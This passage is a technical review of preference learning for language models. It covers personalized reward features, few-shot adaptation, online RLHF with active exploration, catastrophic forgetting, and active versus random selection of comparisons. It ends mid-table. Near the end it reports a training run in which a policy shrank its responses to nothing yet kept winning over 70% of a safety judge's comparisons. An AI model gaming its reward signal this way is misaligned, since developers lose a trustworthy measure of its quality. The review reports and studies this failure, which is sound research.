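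On six new tasks, the method was given one twentieth of the comparisons that PEBBLE, a leading earlier method, had used. It solved almost all of the tasks nearly every time, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few comparisons. A version that started from the same pretrained parameters but continued training without returning to them did worse.

The method needed fewer comparisons on each new task because it had already used 1.5 million from earlier tasks. A program could label those with each task's reward function, so people didn't have to. Nobody has a reward function for human taste, so the prior data for a chatbot must come from people or from models that imitate them.

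Hejna and Sadigh also tested the method with four people who knew the field, each of whom gave 48 answers on a simple reaching task. All four got better results with it than with PEBBLE. Each mistake matters more when there are so few labels, and performance began to fall when fewer than about 75% of a person's answers matched the true goal.

### Shared features with personal weights

MAML adapts a whole network. Most of the later methods for language models fit only a few numbers per person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, call their version a reward-feature model (RFM). Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call theirs PReF, and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use the same basic formula:

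r(x, y) = w₁ · φ₁(x, y) + w₂ · φ₂(x, y) + … + w_d · φ_d(x, y)

Each φ is a feature, a score that a neural network computes for response y to prompt x. The features are the same for everyone, and only the weights w differ from person to person.

Suppose responses are scored on two features, brevity and humour. Response A scores 2 for brevity and 0 for humour, and response B scores 0 and 1. Someone who weights the features at 1 and 0.5 gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 0.5, so by the Bradley-Terry formula they choose A 82% of the time. Someone with weights of −0.5 and 1 gives A a total of −1 and B a total of 1, and chooses A 12% of the time. An ordinary reward model has to make the same prediction for both people.

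During training, the system fits the features and everyone's weights together, using comparisons that carry an anonymous ID for each person. When a new person arrives, it freezes the features and fits only that person's weights. Fitting the weights alone is logistic regression, a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a poor local solution. PReF fits six or eight weights per person on top of a network with half a billion parameters.

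Learning the features is harder. Predictions depend only on the products of weights and features, so doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training from a random start gave unstable results. They instead start from the main patterns in a table of who preferred what, which they extract by singular value decomposition, and they penalize large weights. The table has to contain many people's judgements of the same pairs, which most public datasets lack.

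Who should supply the training data? For a given model and a large number of raters, the bound that Barreto and colleagues prove on the gap between training error and true error is roughly

gap ≤ √( 2g · (between + within / n) / m )

Here m is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons from each. "Between" is the variance in average loss across raters, "within" is the typical variance of the loss for a single rater, and g depends on how certain the bound should be. More comparisons per rater shrink only the "within" term, while more raters shrink the whole bound. For 10,000 comparisons, the bound favours 10,000 people with one comparison each over 100 people with 100 each. But someone who answers once reveals little about their own weights, so a developer who wants to learn features will need a split between these two.

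*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) needs no data from earlier users because its prior knowledge comes from a language model's training. It gives GPT-4o a questionnaire without anyone's answers and has it propose 20 features that distinguish the responses. A small language model then scores every response from 1 to 5 on each feature, and the system fits 20 weights to a person's answers.

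Once the system has the weights, it still has to produce a response that suits the person. It can generate many candidates and pick the one with the highest personal score, or use methods that steer a language model towards a weighted mix of rewards as it generates text. FaST can also fine-tune a separate model for each user.

### Comparisons in the prompt

The simplest method changes none of the language model's parameters. The developer puts a person's earlier comparisons into the prompt, marks the response the person chose in each, and adds a new question. The model then predicts which response this person would choose, or writes one to suit them. In a variant, the model first writes a description of the person.

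Language models have predicted users' choices poorly when given examples of their comparisons in the prompt. Barreto and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten comparisons from each simulated user, and both models predicted further choices no better than chance. RFM was right about 70% of the time. In ELIP, one of Thonet and colleagues' datasets, simulated users chose among four explanations, so chance accuracy was 25%. Small language models with the examples in their prompts scored 27% to 30%, or 33% to 38% if they wrote a description first. FaST, which uses feature weights, scored 75%.

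There are reasons to interpret these failures cautiously. Barreto and colleagues' users liked or disliked properties such as the number of adverbs, and training on human writing does little to prepare a model for such preferences. Thonet and colleagues suspect that the answer format, a number identifying the chosen response, was unnatural for a language model. When one of the same small models wrote responses instead of choosing among them, the version that first described the user beat unpersonalized responses 75% of the time, as judged by a language model. The best versions of FaST reached 77% to 78%.

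Newer models may also do better, though a test on real people's choices offers only modest support for this. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) gave GPT-5.2 eight of a person's choices between app screens. It predicted that person's other choices 57% of the time, and more examples didn't consistently help. A method built on other people's choices reached 62%.

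### How few answers are enough?

In most of the published tests, between 5 and 30 comparisons from a user are enough to beat a shared reward model. RFM adapted well to 500 new simulated users with 30 comparisons each, and more comparisons helped only slightly. PReF overtook the shared model after five. It chose each question by finding the pair whose score difference was most uncertain given the user's earlier answers, and 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as 40 random ones. Training a separate reward model for each user took about 25 times as many comparisons as PReF.

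FaST kept its accuracy on ELIP with as few as 16 answers. Each answer picked the best of four responses, so 16 answers amount to 48 pairwise comparisons. Thonet and colleagues also set aside a quarter of the questions for validation, which is impossible with only 16 answers in total.

Almost all of these users were simulated, and some followed the same formula that was being tested. Barreto and colleagues' users chose whichever response had the higher weighted sum of 13 features. Most of Bose and colleagues' simulated users scored responses with a weighted sum of ten published reward models' scores. With nine comparisons per new user, LoRe predicted those users' choices 93% to 96% of the time. Such tests show that the method can find the weights if the formula is right, but real people's preferences may not follow any weighted sum.

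Bose and colleagues' results are lower and less even on real people's choices. They trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries by 20 of Stiennon and colleagues' workers, then adapted to 20 other workers from that project with 50 comparisons each. LoRe predicted 66.7% of the new workers' choices, against 64.3% for a shared model. With less training data from the first 20 workers, the figures were 66.2% and 60.0%. There was little room for improvement, since even the researchers on Stiennon and colleagues' project agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

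With about four comparisons per new user, LoRe reached 71% on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from 75 countries, while the shared model reached 61%. Those four comparisons gained more than fifty did on summaries, perhaps because PRISM's participants differ more than workers who all judge summaries. But two other personalization methods scored 58% and 59% on the same new users, below the shared model, so adapting to so few comparisons can also be worse than not adapting.

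### Tests on new people

Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, who each compared two responses to 30 prompts. PReF chose the first 15 comparisons and used the answers to fit the person's weights on features it had learned from simulated users. In the other 15, one response came from GPT-4o, and the other was a revision of it that scored well under the person's weights. The volunteers didn't know the test had two parts. The personalized responses had a win rate of 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.

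The 28 volunteers made 420 judgements in the second part. If these had been independent, the interval would have run from about 62.5% to 71.5%, less than half as wide as the reported one. Shenfeld and colleagues don't state how they calculated their interval, but its width makes sense if they treated people rather than judgements as the unit of sampling.

That is the right way to do it, because some volunteers chose the personalized response almost every time and others were close to indifferent. Once a volunteer has chosen it fourteen times, a fifteenth choice adds very little information about that volunteer and none about the next. Judging by the width of the interval, the 420 judgements carried about as much information as 92 independent ones.

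As in Barreto and colleagues' bound, the variance of the average win rate is (between + within / n) / m, here with m volunteers and n judgements from each. Working backwards from the interval suggests that unlimited further questions to the same 28 people would narrow it only from ±9.6 points to about ±8.8, while another 28 people with 15 questions each would narrow it to about ±6.8. (The paper's breakdown by person shows 25 participants, which would change these estimates slightly.) Such an interval doesn't correct for who took part, and these volunteers were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, with a focus on science and engineering.

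Peng and colleagues ran a test in 2026 that used people's choices at both stages. Twenty people first judged the same 600 pairs of app screens. For a new user, the method starts with equal weights on these twenty people and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, as in the example with three types. The user answers eight questions, each chosen for its expected information gain, in two or three minutes. To predict the user's choice between two new screens, the method finds the 100 most similar pairs already judged and takes a weighted vote.

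Twelve new users then compared freshly generated screens. For each of 20 prompts, GPT-5.2 produced 16 candidates based on the user's written description of their taste. Screens chosen by the eight-question method won 60% of their comparisons, while those chosen by a GPT-5.2 judge that had read the description won 51%. The eight-question method came first in 96.8% of resamples of the participants.

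Another of Peng and colleagues' experiments suggests that the eight answers contributed little. In a test on the original twenty people, each of whom took a turn as the newcomer, the method predicted 61.1% of choices with no answers from the newcomer and 62.1% with eight, so nearly all of its accuracy came from what other people had chosen.

Neither study made the comparison that would show how much personalization helped. Peng and colleagues didn't test their method without the eight answers, and Shenfeld and colleagues didn't show volunteers responses revised to suit somebody else. If a polite, engaging revision pleases most people, part of the 67% doesn't reflect personal taste.

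### People unlike the training population

In the example with three types, a newcomer might choose A 70% of the time, which matches none of them. After many such questions, the weights will settle almost entirely on the second type, because 50% fits the answers better than 90% does. The system will then assign high confidence to a type that doesn't match the newcomer, and further questions of this kind won't help.

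Methods with shared features have a similar limit. If someone cares about accuracy and no feature measures it, no set of weights will capture their taste. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest this may be why some volunteers were indifferent, since the simulated users in their study varied in only seven attributes, such as length and formality. Hejna and Sadigh expect training a reward model from scratch to work better than adapting one when the task is very different from the earlier ones.

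One reply is that a shared reward model serves unusual people even worse. Thonet and colleagues give the example of Grog, a simulated barbarian in a role-playing game. GPT-4o labelled the actions Grog would choose, but the options were too tame for him, and even the chosen ones averaged only 2.9 out of 5 for how well they suited him. FaST still learned his general preferences from these choices and produced new actions that averaged 3.3, because its features happened to cover what was unusual about him.

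Another option is to recruit more raters for the training stage, so that fewer new users are unlike all of them. RFM's accuracy on new users rose with the number of raters. A system could also move gradually to a separate model for each person, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that such a model needed more than 500 comparisons to reach its full accuracy.

### When people mostly agree

Personalization can't help much if everyone wants the same thing. Barreto and colleagues show that in this case a model with personal weights may need more training data than a shared one to do equally well.

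Adapting to individual users helps only when their differences change which response is better. With the three types above, a system that must give everyone the same response pleases 50% of users whichever it picks. Using each user's type, it can give A to the first and B to the third, and please 77%. Now suppose the types choose A with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Giving everyone A pleases 80% of users, and using their types adds nothing because A is still the best choice for each type.

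LoRe still gained three percentage points on the simulated users that Bose and colleagues call "near uniform". But these users were far from identical, because one or two of the ten reward models dominated a typical user's weights. In tests that used published reward models as users, Barreto and colleagues dropped every example on which two or fewer models disagreed with the majority. RFM matched or beat the shared model in most of these tests, but they covered only contested questions.

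How much people disagree depends on the product. In Peng and colleagues' data, two people agreed on 72% of pairs of form screens but only 54% to 57% of pairs of login or media player screens. A developer can measure this in advance by having several people judge the same pairs. But low agreement alone doesn't show that people have firm tastes, which a system needs if it is to learn anything. If twenty people split ten to ten, they may have firm and opposite tastes, or they may hardly care and choose almost at random. The developer has to ask the same people again to find out which. Thirteen of Peng and colleagues' participants went back over the most divisive pairs and kept 93% of their choices, but they could see what they had chosen the first time.

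## The case for updating the model as feedback arrives

The few-shot methods learn from a person's answers once and then stop. Online methods keep learning for as long as feedback arrives, and their advocates argue that this makes the later questions better. A summarizer early in training might invent facts, so labelers spend their time rejecting inaccurate summaries. If the model learns from those answers straight away, its next summaries will be more accurate, and the labelers can choose between accurate summaries that differ in emphasis. In offline training, they would keep rejecting invented facts until the label budget ran out.

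In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that crowdworkers' choices were harder to predict when the replies were better. Their final reward model predicted 74% of choices between an initial chatbot's replies, 70% when an early reward model had filtered the replies, and 67% when the replies came from policies already trained on preferences. These harder choices may have been more informative, but some of the drop in accuracy could also be noise, because people choose less consistently when both replies are good.

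### Two early systems

Ziegler and colleagues trained one summarizer online, on labels that arrived throughout training, and another offline, on labels for the starting model's summaries only. Each had 60,000 labels. Evaluators preferred the online version's summary for 64% of Reddit posts (71% according to the paper's introduction) and 65% of news articles. On two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a happy or a vividly descriptive style, online and offline training did equally well with 5,000 labels.

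The summarization result is weaker than it looks. Training runs varied considerably, and repeating them with human labelers was expensive. In the same evaluation, the Reddit summarizer trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time, which is hard to explain except as noise.

The online system was also difficult to run. A bug in labeling, reward modeling or policy training would break the whole process, and the team often had to switch to offline training to find it. Quality control was harder too, because the reward model might have trained on a poor labeler's answers before anyone identified that labeler. The final summarizer copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones, perhaps because some of them used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues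 partly blame online collection for their failure to catch this, and planned to collect labels in batches in future.

Roughly once a week for about five weeks, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic put their best policies into a chat interface, where crowdworkers picked the better of two replies. Each time, they added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies. This produced 22,000 comparisons. They called the method "iterated online" training, but it is periodic training by the definitions introduced earlier, because they trained new models in each round.

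To check that the benefit didn't come from extra data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons of the initial chatbot's replies, while the other used equal parts from the initial chatbot, the filtered replies and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Only a third of its data came from the weekly policies, though, so the test is stronger evidence for collecting comparisons on better replies than for updating weekly. The pool of crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues expect that its quality improved, so the later comparisons may have had better labels as well as better replies.

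The 2025 book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists two main challenges with preference data: it is expensive and complex to collect, and it needs to be collected on the current model's responses.

### Google DeepMind's online system

Asghari and colleagues replace the repeated retraining with small, continual updates. Their policy starts as a nine-billion-parameter Gemma language model trained on sample answers but not on preferences. The prompts come from an internal Google collection covering writing, coding, mathematics, science and other subjects, with 200,000 used for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

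The simulated annotator is a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It chooses between two responses at random, with probabilities set by the Bradley-Terry formula, so, like a person, it can choose differently when shown the same pair again.

They compared four algorithms: offline training, periodic training, online training with randomly drawn pairs, and online training with what they call information-directed exploration. In the last one, the simulated annotator judges the pair of responses on which 100 versions of the reward model disagree most. The policy draws each token from the five most probable ones, which keeps the responses varied. Once the annotator has judged a batch of 64 pairs, the models update in three steps.

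1. The reward model takes a small step towards predicting these choices, and the 100 versions do the same.
2. The policy takes a step based on the updated reward model's predictions, both for the labelled pairs and for pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.
3. The policy takes another step on 64 further prompts, for which only the reward model judges the responses.

The policy trains on the reward model's predictions rather than directly on labels. These predictions require no additional labels, so 64 labels support policy updates on 128 prompts. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy online without a reward model. This did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than their online method.

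The 100 versions share one language model, and each adds two small networks to it. The first has random parameters that never change, while the second learns from the comparisons. In regions with many comparisons, the second network can learn to offset the first, so the versions agree. Elsewhere, they still disagree because their random networks differ. Together, these networks add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

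In one example from Asghari and colleagues, the task was to classify a remark about the water in vegetables as positive or negative. The least disputed pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between them would reveal almost nothing. The most disputed pair was "positive" and "Neutral". The reward model still had its initial parameters, so the disagreement came from random starting values. Even without any labels, the system could avoid requesting a choice between two versions of the same answer.

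### Preventing collapse

Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, a pattern that Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". Their remedy is a small change to the policy update. For a response Y compared with another response Y′, the update follows the direction

(p − ½ + ε) · ∇ log π(Y | x) − β · (gradient of the penalty for leaving the anchor)

Here p is the reward model's predicted chance that Y beats Y′, and ε is a small positive number, called an affirmative nudge, that is added. The first term raises the probability of Y when the number in brackets is positive and lowers it when negative. The update uses each pair twice, once in each order.

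If Y has a 90% chance of winning, Y gets a weight of +0.4 and Y′ gets −0.4 without the nudge. With the nudge, and ε set to 0.05 (an invented value), the weights become +0.45 and −0.35. If Y has only a 52% chance, the weights change from +0.02 and −0.02 to +0.07 and +0.03, so both responses become more likely.

The nudge may help because a response's log-probability can't rise above 0 but can fall without limit, so training can keep pushing down the losing responses. This moves probability to other text, some of which the policy would never generate during training because it samples only from the five most probable tokens. Errors in that text would go unnoticed until a token outside the top five became probable enough to be sampled. The nudge counteracts this by adding some probability back to every response the policy wrote.

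Two older ways to deal with the collapse were to return to a copy of the policy saved before it happened or to delay it by making each update smaller. Both gave worse results than the nudge in Asghari and colleagues' tests.

The penalty in the second term also differs from the usual KL penalty, which ties the policy to its starting model. This one ties the policy to a moving average of its own parameters, which follows the policy as training continues. It therefore limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move from the starting model. That suits a stream with no planned end, but the system needs new labels to keep the reward model accurate as the responses change.

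### Ten times fewer labels

The trained policy and the starting model each answered the 1,000 held-out prompts, always choosing the most probable next token. The win rate was the simulated annotator's average probability of preferring the trained policy's response. With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier work on active exploration had found gains of two to five times.

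A multiple-choice problem illustrates the difference. A man walked at 10 km/h, and would have gone 20 km further at 14 km/h. How far did he walk? The offline policy set up the right equations but made a mistake in the algebra and answered 33.33 km, which wasn't one of the options. The exploring policy worked out that he had walked for five hours and gave the correct answer, 50 km. This is one of a few examples chosen for being simple and extreme, so it doesn't show how often such differences occur.

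The tenfold gain comes from the whole system, including how it chooses pairs. Online training with randomly drawn pairs also beat offline training, but by less.

The comparison with periodic training is less informative at 20,000 labels. Each periodic round lasted 25,600 labels, so the periodic method was still in its first round, using labels on the starting model's responses. Bai and colleagues' weekly rounds were shorter, averaging about 4,400 comparisons. Asghari and colleagues say that shorter rounds improve periodic training but make it computationally demanding. A developer with computing power to spare might therefore get part of the tenfold gain from shorter rounds, without building an online system.

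The same simulator labeled the training data and judged the final results. Ziegler and colleagues had already called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose labels trained it, since the model may have learned their quirks. Here, a method that learns the simulator's quirks sooner will get a higher win rate as a result. All four algorithms benefit from this, but the one that learns fastest may benefit most.

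Nobody outside Google can easily check the result. Asghari and colleagues say they don't intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce it, and the prompts are internal. They developed all four algorithms by trial and error, so readers can't tell whether the offline method received as much tuning as the others. They did help the offline method by saving many versions of its policy during training and keeping the one with the highest win rate on the 1,000 prompts reserved for choosing settings.

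### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need only 1 million labels to match offline training on 1 billion. They fitted a curve to each method's results:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the win rate after n labels, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The win rate is 50% when n equals a, and the exponent b determines how quickly it then approaches 100%. The paper's text doesn't give the fitted values.

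To find the gain at a given number of labels, we look for the number of offline labels that gives the same win rate and divide it by the number of online labels. If a is the same for both methods, this simplifies to

gain = (n/a)^(ρ − 1)

where ρ is the online exponent divided by the offline exponent. The gain therefore keeps growing with n whenever ρ is greater than 1, and small changes in ρ matter more as n increases. The following table uses an invented value of 1,000 for a.

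| Ratio of exponents, ρ | Gain at 20,000 labels | Gain at 1 million labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 11-fold | About 250-fold |
| 2 | 20-fold | 1,000-fold |

A measured gain of "more than tenfold" fits either row, and distinguishing between them would require very precise win rates. If the offline exponent is 0.1, the two rows correspond to online exponents of 0.18 and 0.2. From 1,000 labels onward, the two online curves differ by at most two percentage points. At 1 million labels, the win rates are 86% and 87%, but one curve implies a gain four times as large as the other.

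A large saving in labels can also correspond to a moderate gain in quality. With the same invented numbers, offline training would have a win rate of 75% at 1 million labels, 12 points below the better online curve. Because the offline curve is so flat, closing that gap would take 1 billion labels, 1,000 times as many. For a developer who can collect 1 million labels with either method, the 12 points matter more than the factor of 1,000.

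The projection extends far beyond the experiment, which used 200,000 training prompts with one comparison each. One million labels is five times that number, and 1 billion is 5,000 times. The formula also assumes that both methods would approach a 100% win rate if they had enough labels. If offline training levelled off at a lower win rate, no number of labels would let it catch up, and the gain would become infinite. If the online method levelled off first, its advantage would stop growing. The newsletter *The Weekly Salt* similarly concluded in *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* that the gain within the simulator looks solid, but that nobody has measured the thousandfold gain.

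### When new questions don't help

A model that updates after every batch may still collect uninformative comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves this for some optimistic methods. An optimistic method treats an uncertain response as though it were as good as the data allow, which encourages the policy to try it.

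Their first example has one good response, with a true score of 1, and two bad ones, each with a score of 0. The method tracks its uncertainty about each bad response relative to the good one. If the good response hasn't been tried yet, either bad response could still turn out to be much better, so the optimistic policy almost always produces a bad one. Both responses in each question come from this policy, so the labeler keeps comparing one bad response with the other. The answers give no information about the good response, so the uncertainty doesn't shrink.

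With a probability of at least 16%, the policy remains at least half a point below the best achievable objective (score minus KL penalty) for

½ · exp(r_max / β)

rounds, where r_max is the largest score the method considers possible and β is the strength of the KL penalty. If r_max is 1 and β is 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds.

Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy. The second response then improves along with the first, and the comparison addresses the uncertainty that led the policy to change. If the second response always came from the starting model and that model were poor, the current policy's response would nearly always win, and the answers wouldn't help the method choose between two good responses.

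The method's regret, the total quality lost while learning, provably grows at most in proportion to T^((β+1)/(β+2)) after T rounds, ignoring other factors. When β is close to 0, this is roughly the square root of T, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the limit on the average loss per round. The proof covers a fixed list of responses with no prompts, a far simpler setting than a language model.

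Asghari and colleagues also take both responses from the current policy. Their policy update has no bonus for uncertain responses, so Li and Yan's result doesn't apply to it directly. But the system can only collect feedback on responses that its policy generates. If all 16 responses contain the same mistake, choosing the most disputed of the 120 possible pairs won't help.

Training on preferences tends to narrow the range of responses that a policy gives. Bai and colleagues worried that this would reduce the variety of their data. They partly dealt with the problem by showing crowdworkers replies from several policies at once, saved at different points in training and in different rounds. An online system could do the same, but some of its responses would then come from older policies.

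### Forgetting over a long stream

Unlike periodic training, Asghari and colleagues' online system doesn't return to old comparisons, so training on later batches can undo what the model learned from earlier ones. Severe cases are called catastrophic forgetting.

Their experiment was unlikely to reveal it, because the prompts came in random order. Coding, writing and mathematics questions were mixed throughout, so no subject disappeared for long. In real use, the mix may change over time. A chat service might receive many homework questions during term and few in the holidays, and a new product might attract users who want different things from earlier users.

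Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, tested what happens when the goal changes. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one kind of preference and then on another, using four datasets and trying both orders for each. After each stage, they measured the share of test pairs for which the model favoured the preferred response more strongly than it had before any of this training. A score of 50% means no overall change.

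| First goal, then second goal | Score on the first goal after stage 1 | Score on the first goal after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, then harmless (HH-RLHF) | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| Harmless, then helpful (HH-RLHF) | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| Verbosity, then coherence (HelpSteer2) | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| Coherence, then verbosity (HelpSteer2) | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| Harmless, then helpful (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 95.6% | 95.9% |

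HH-RLHF consists of the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected. In the first row, harmlessness training removed about two thirds of the gain in helpfulness. In the last row, it removed none, perhaps because the harmlessness labels in that dataset give a much stronger signal.

Bhandari and colleagues found that the two goals' updates were almost at right angles in every dataset. This points to indirect drift as the cause of the loss, with little sign that the second goal pushes the parameters in the opposite direction from the first. They call this evidence suggestive because they measured only the small set of extra parameters that they trained.

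These were two-stage runs on fixed datasets, whereas online learning uses the current policy's own responses, which seems to matter. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that language models forgot substantially less under reinforcement learning than when they learned to imitate given answers, and attributes most of the difference to training on the model's own responses. Responses sampled at the start of each pass through the data also reduced forgetting, so they don't have to be completely fresh.

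Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that such results make reinforcement learning look safer than it is. Some of the earlier tests used datasets two to seven years older than the model, whose original training data may have included similar material, making the tasks easier to retain. Luo and colleagues used five newer tasks that combine images and text, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Models trained on these tasks one after another with standard reinforcement learning showed catastrophic forgetting.

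The two findings are compatible, since reinforcement learning can cause less forgetting than imitation and still cause a lot. Luo and colleagues' tasks have correct answers, so their results may not carry over exactly to preferences.

Their explanation does apply to preference learning, because it concerns the KL penalty. The usual penalty measures how much the policy has changed on the prompts it is training on now. If the stream has moved from coding to poetry, the penalty limits changes in how the model writes poems, but it does not check what has happened to its code. Luo and colleagues prove that the loss on an old task is at most

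B · √(H · D / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of a response in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token between the old and new policies. The important detail is that D must come from the *old* task's prompts and the old policy's responses to them. For rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of up to 100 tokens, a divergence of 0.0002 per token guarantees a loss of at most 0.1. At 0.02 per token, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing.

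Luo and colleagues assume that the developer no longer has the old prompts, so their method uses the model's parameters instead. After each task, it adds the parameters that changed the most to a protected list, then penalizes further changes to them during later tasks. They reason that parameters that change a lot during a task tend to be important for performance on it. They report that this method reduced forgetting in models of three sizes and that the models could still learn new tasks.

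Results from robot control are more encouraging. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when robots learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning, without any special protection against it. Each robot learned from its own current behaviour, started from a large pretrained model, and trained only a small set of added parameters. Removing any one of these three conditions led to catastrophic forgetting. Bhandari and colleagues' models met the last two conditions but learned from fixed datasets, which fits with their partial forgetting.

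Asghari and colleagues' system meets the first condition, but it has to prevent forgetting in its reward model as well as its policy. If the reward model forgets what people want from code, the policy will train on inaccurate rewards the next time coding prompts arrive, even if it learns from its own responses.

Developers who keep their old comparisons can mix some of them into each reward-model update, which uses more compute but no new labels. They can also measure the divergence in Luo and colleagues' formula without any labels, by comparing the current policy with an earlier copy on last month's prompts.

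## Does choosing comparisons beat picking them at random?

Sceptics of active learning argue that random comparisons are already good enough. Pretraining gives a large model most of its knowledge, and preference training mainly changes how the model presents it. When such a model writes several responses to a prompt, the responses usually differ in ways that people care about. They are also typical of what the model currently writes, so a person's choice between any two of them is relevant to its training. Picking two at random takes almost no computation.

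If this is right, there is a limit to how many labels any acquisition rule can save. Suppose 80% of random pairs are equally useful and the model learns nothing from the other 20%. A perfect rule would avoid the useless pairs, so the model would learn as much from 100 chosen labels as from 125 random ones. If only 10% of random pairs were useful, 100 chosen labels would be as useful as 1,000 random ones. Advocates of choosing comparisons expect the share of useless pairs to grow during training, while sceptics think it stays small because the policy keeps producing varied responses.

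### Oh and colleagues' test

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues tested the sceptics' argument on four open models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses in an existing dataset, then ran 625 steps of online DPO on its own responses. The prompts came from the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of HH-RLHF and from UltraFeedback, a large collection of general instructions.

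They compared drawing pairs at random with a method adapted from Muldrew and colleagues. The adapted method kept the prompts on which the policy had the highest entropy, then chose the pairs whose responses differed most in DPO's implicit score.

Oh and colleagues used six judges: three published reward models (DeBERTa, which is weak, Skywork, which is strong, and Beaver, which is meant for safety) and three sizes of GPT-5. In each run, they used the same judge to label the training pairs and to measure the win rate against the starting model. They repeated every run with three random seeds.

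That gave 27 combinations of task, judge and model. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of them, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Active selection did especially badly with the 7-billion-parameter model. Training on actively chosen pairs barely improved this model, which then beat its starting version 49% to 52% of the time, compared with 53% to 58% after training on random pairs.

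Active selection was also much slower. One cycle of selecting, labelling and updating took 181 seconds on an H200 graphics card, 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection.

### What three runs can show

Three runs per method are few, but the published averages and standard deviations (sd) allow a rough check. The standard error of the difference between two averages is

standard error = √((sd₁² + sd₂²) / 3)

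With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 standard errors to each side, or slightly more if the two standard deviations differ a lot.

For Gemma-2B with the Beaver judge on harmlessness, the average win rate was 54.9% with random selection and 75.9% with active selection. This 21-point difference is large but uncertain, because both standard deviations were about 20 points, which makes the standard error of the difference 16 points. The interval runs from 24 points in favour of random selection to 66 points in favour of active selection.

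The result is much clearer for Qwen3-1.7B with GPT-5-mini. Random selection averaged 85.1% and active selection 66.4%, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.0 points. The interval for the difference between them is about 16 to 21 points.

Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal standard deviations, finds nine significant differences at the 5% level across all 27 combinations, and all nine favour random selection. Two of them only just pass, and chance alone would produce one or two false positives in 27 tests. Even so, this active method seems to have been worse than random selection in several settings, a stronger result than the lack of benefit that Oh and colleagues emphasize.

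The other 18 combinations don't show that the methods are equal. With a standard deviation of 20 points, a study would need about 250 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. With a standard deviation of 3 points, six or seven runs per method would be enough.

### Empty responses and collapsed runs

A high win rate didn't always mean a good policy. In one Gemma-2B run with the Beaver judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 steps and to 4 after 300. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the judge preferred the policy's responses to the starting model's more than 70% of the time. A judge meant for safety may rate an empty response above a risky one. In another failure, a Llama model trained with the DeBERTa judge answered a question about what naphthalene does by saying that an election hadn't been rigged.

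To catch such failures, Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Active selection sometimes looked better on these tests. On the harmlessness task with random selection, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points of accuracy with the Beaver judge and 12.4 points with the DeBERTa judge. With active selection, the average change was less than half a point with either judge. They suggest that active selection may make training more stable when a model is prone to collapse.

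These averages depend on very few runs. The 9.6-point loss had a standard deviation of 15.9 points, which fits one run losing about 28 points while the other two hardly changed. The same arithmetic across all 27 combinations suggests that six of 81 runs collapsed with random selection and three of 81 with active selection. If the selection method made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. One of the three collapses with active selection occurred with a Llama model on UltraFeedback with the DeBERTa judge, where random selection was stable.

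### Thirty models and nine selection methods

Melikidze and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about active learning. They used responses to about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts from 30 models with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters. For each prompt, a selection method picked two of the 30 responses. A large Qwen 3 model, acting as the annotator, scored responses from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the response with the higher average was treated as the preferred one.

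They built a dataset with each of nine selection methods, then used each dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The policy's score is its average on four benchmarks: school mathematics, following checkable instructions, avoiding common misconceptions, and AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the responses. The reward model's score comes from RewardBench 2, which tests whether it ranks good responses above bad ones. The last two columns show gains over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

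| Selection method | Responses judged per prompt | Average quality gap in the chosen pair | Policy's gain | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
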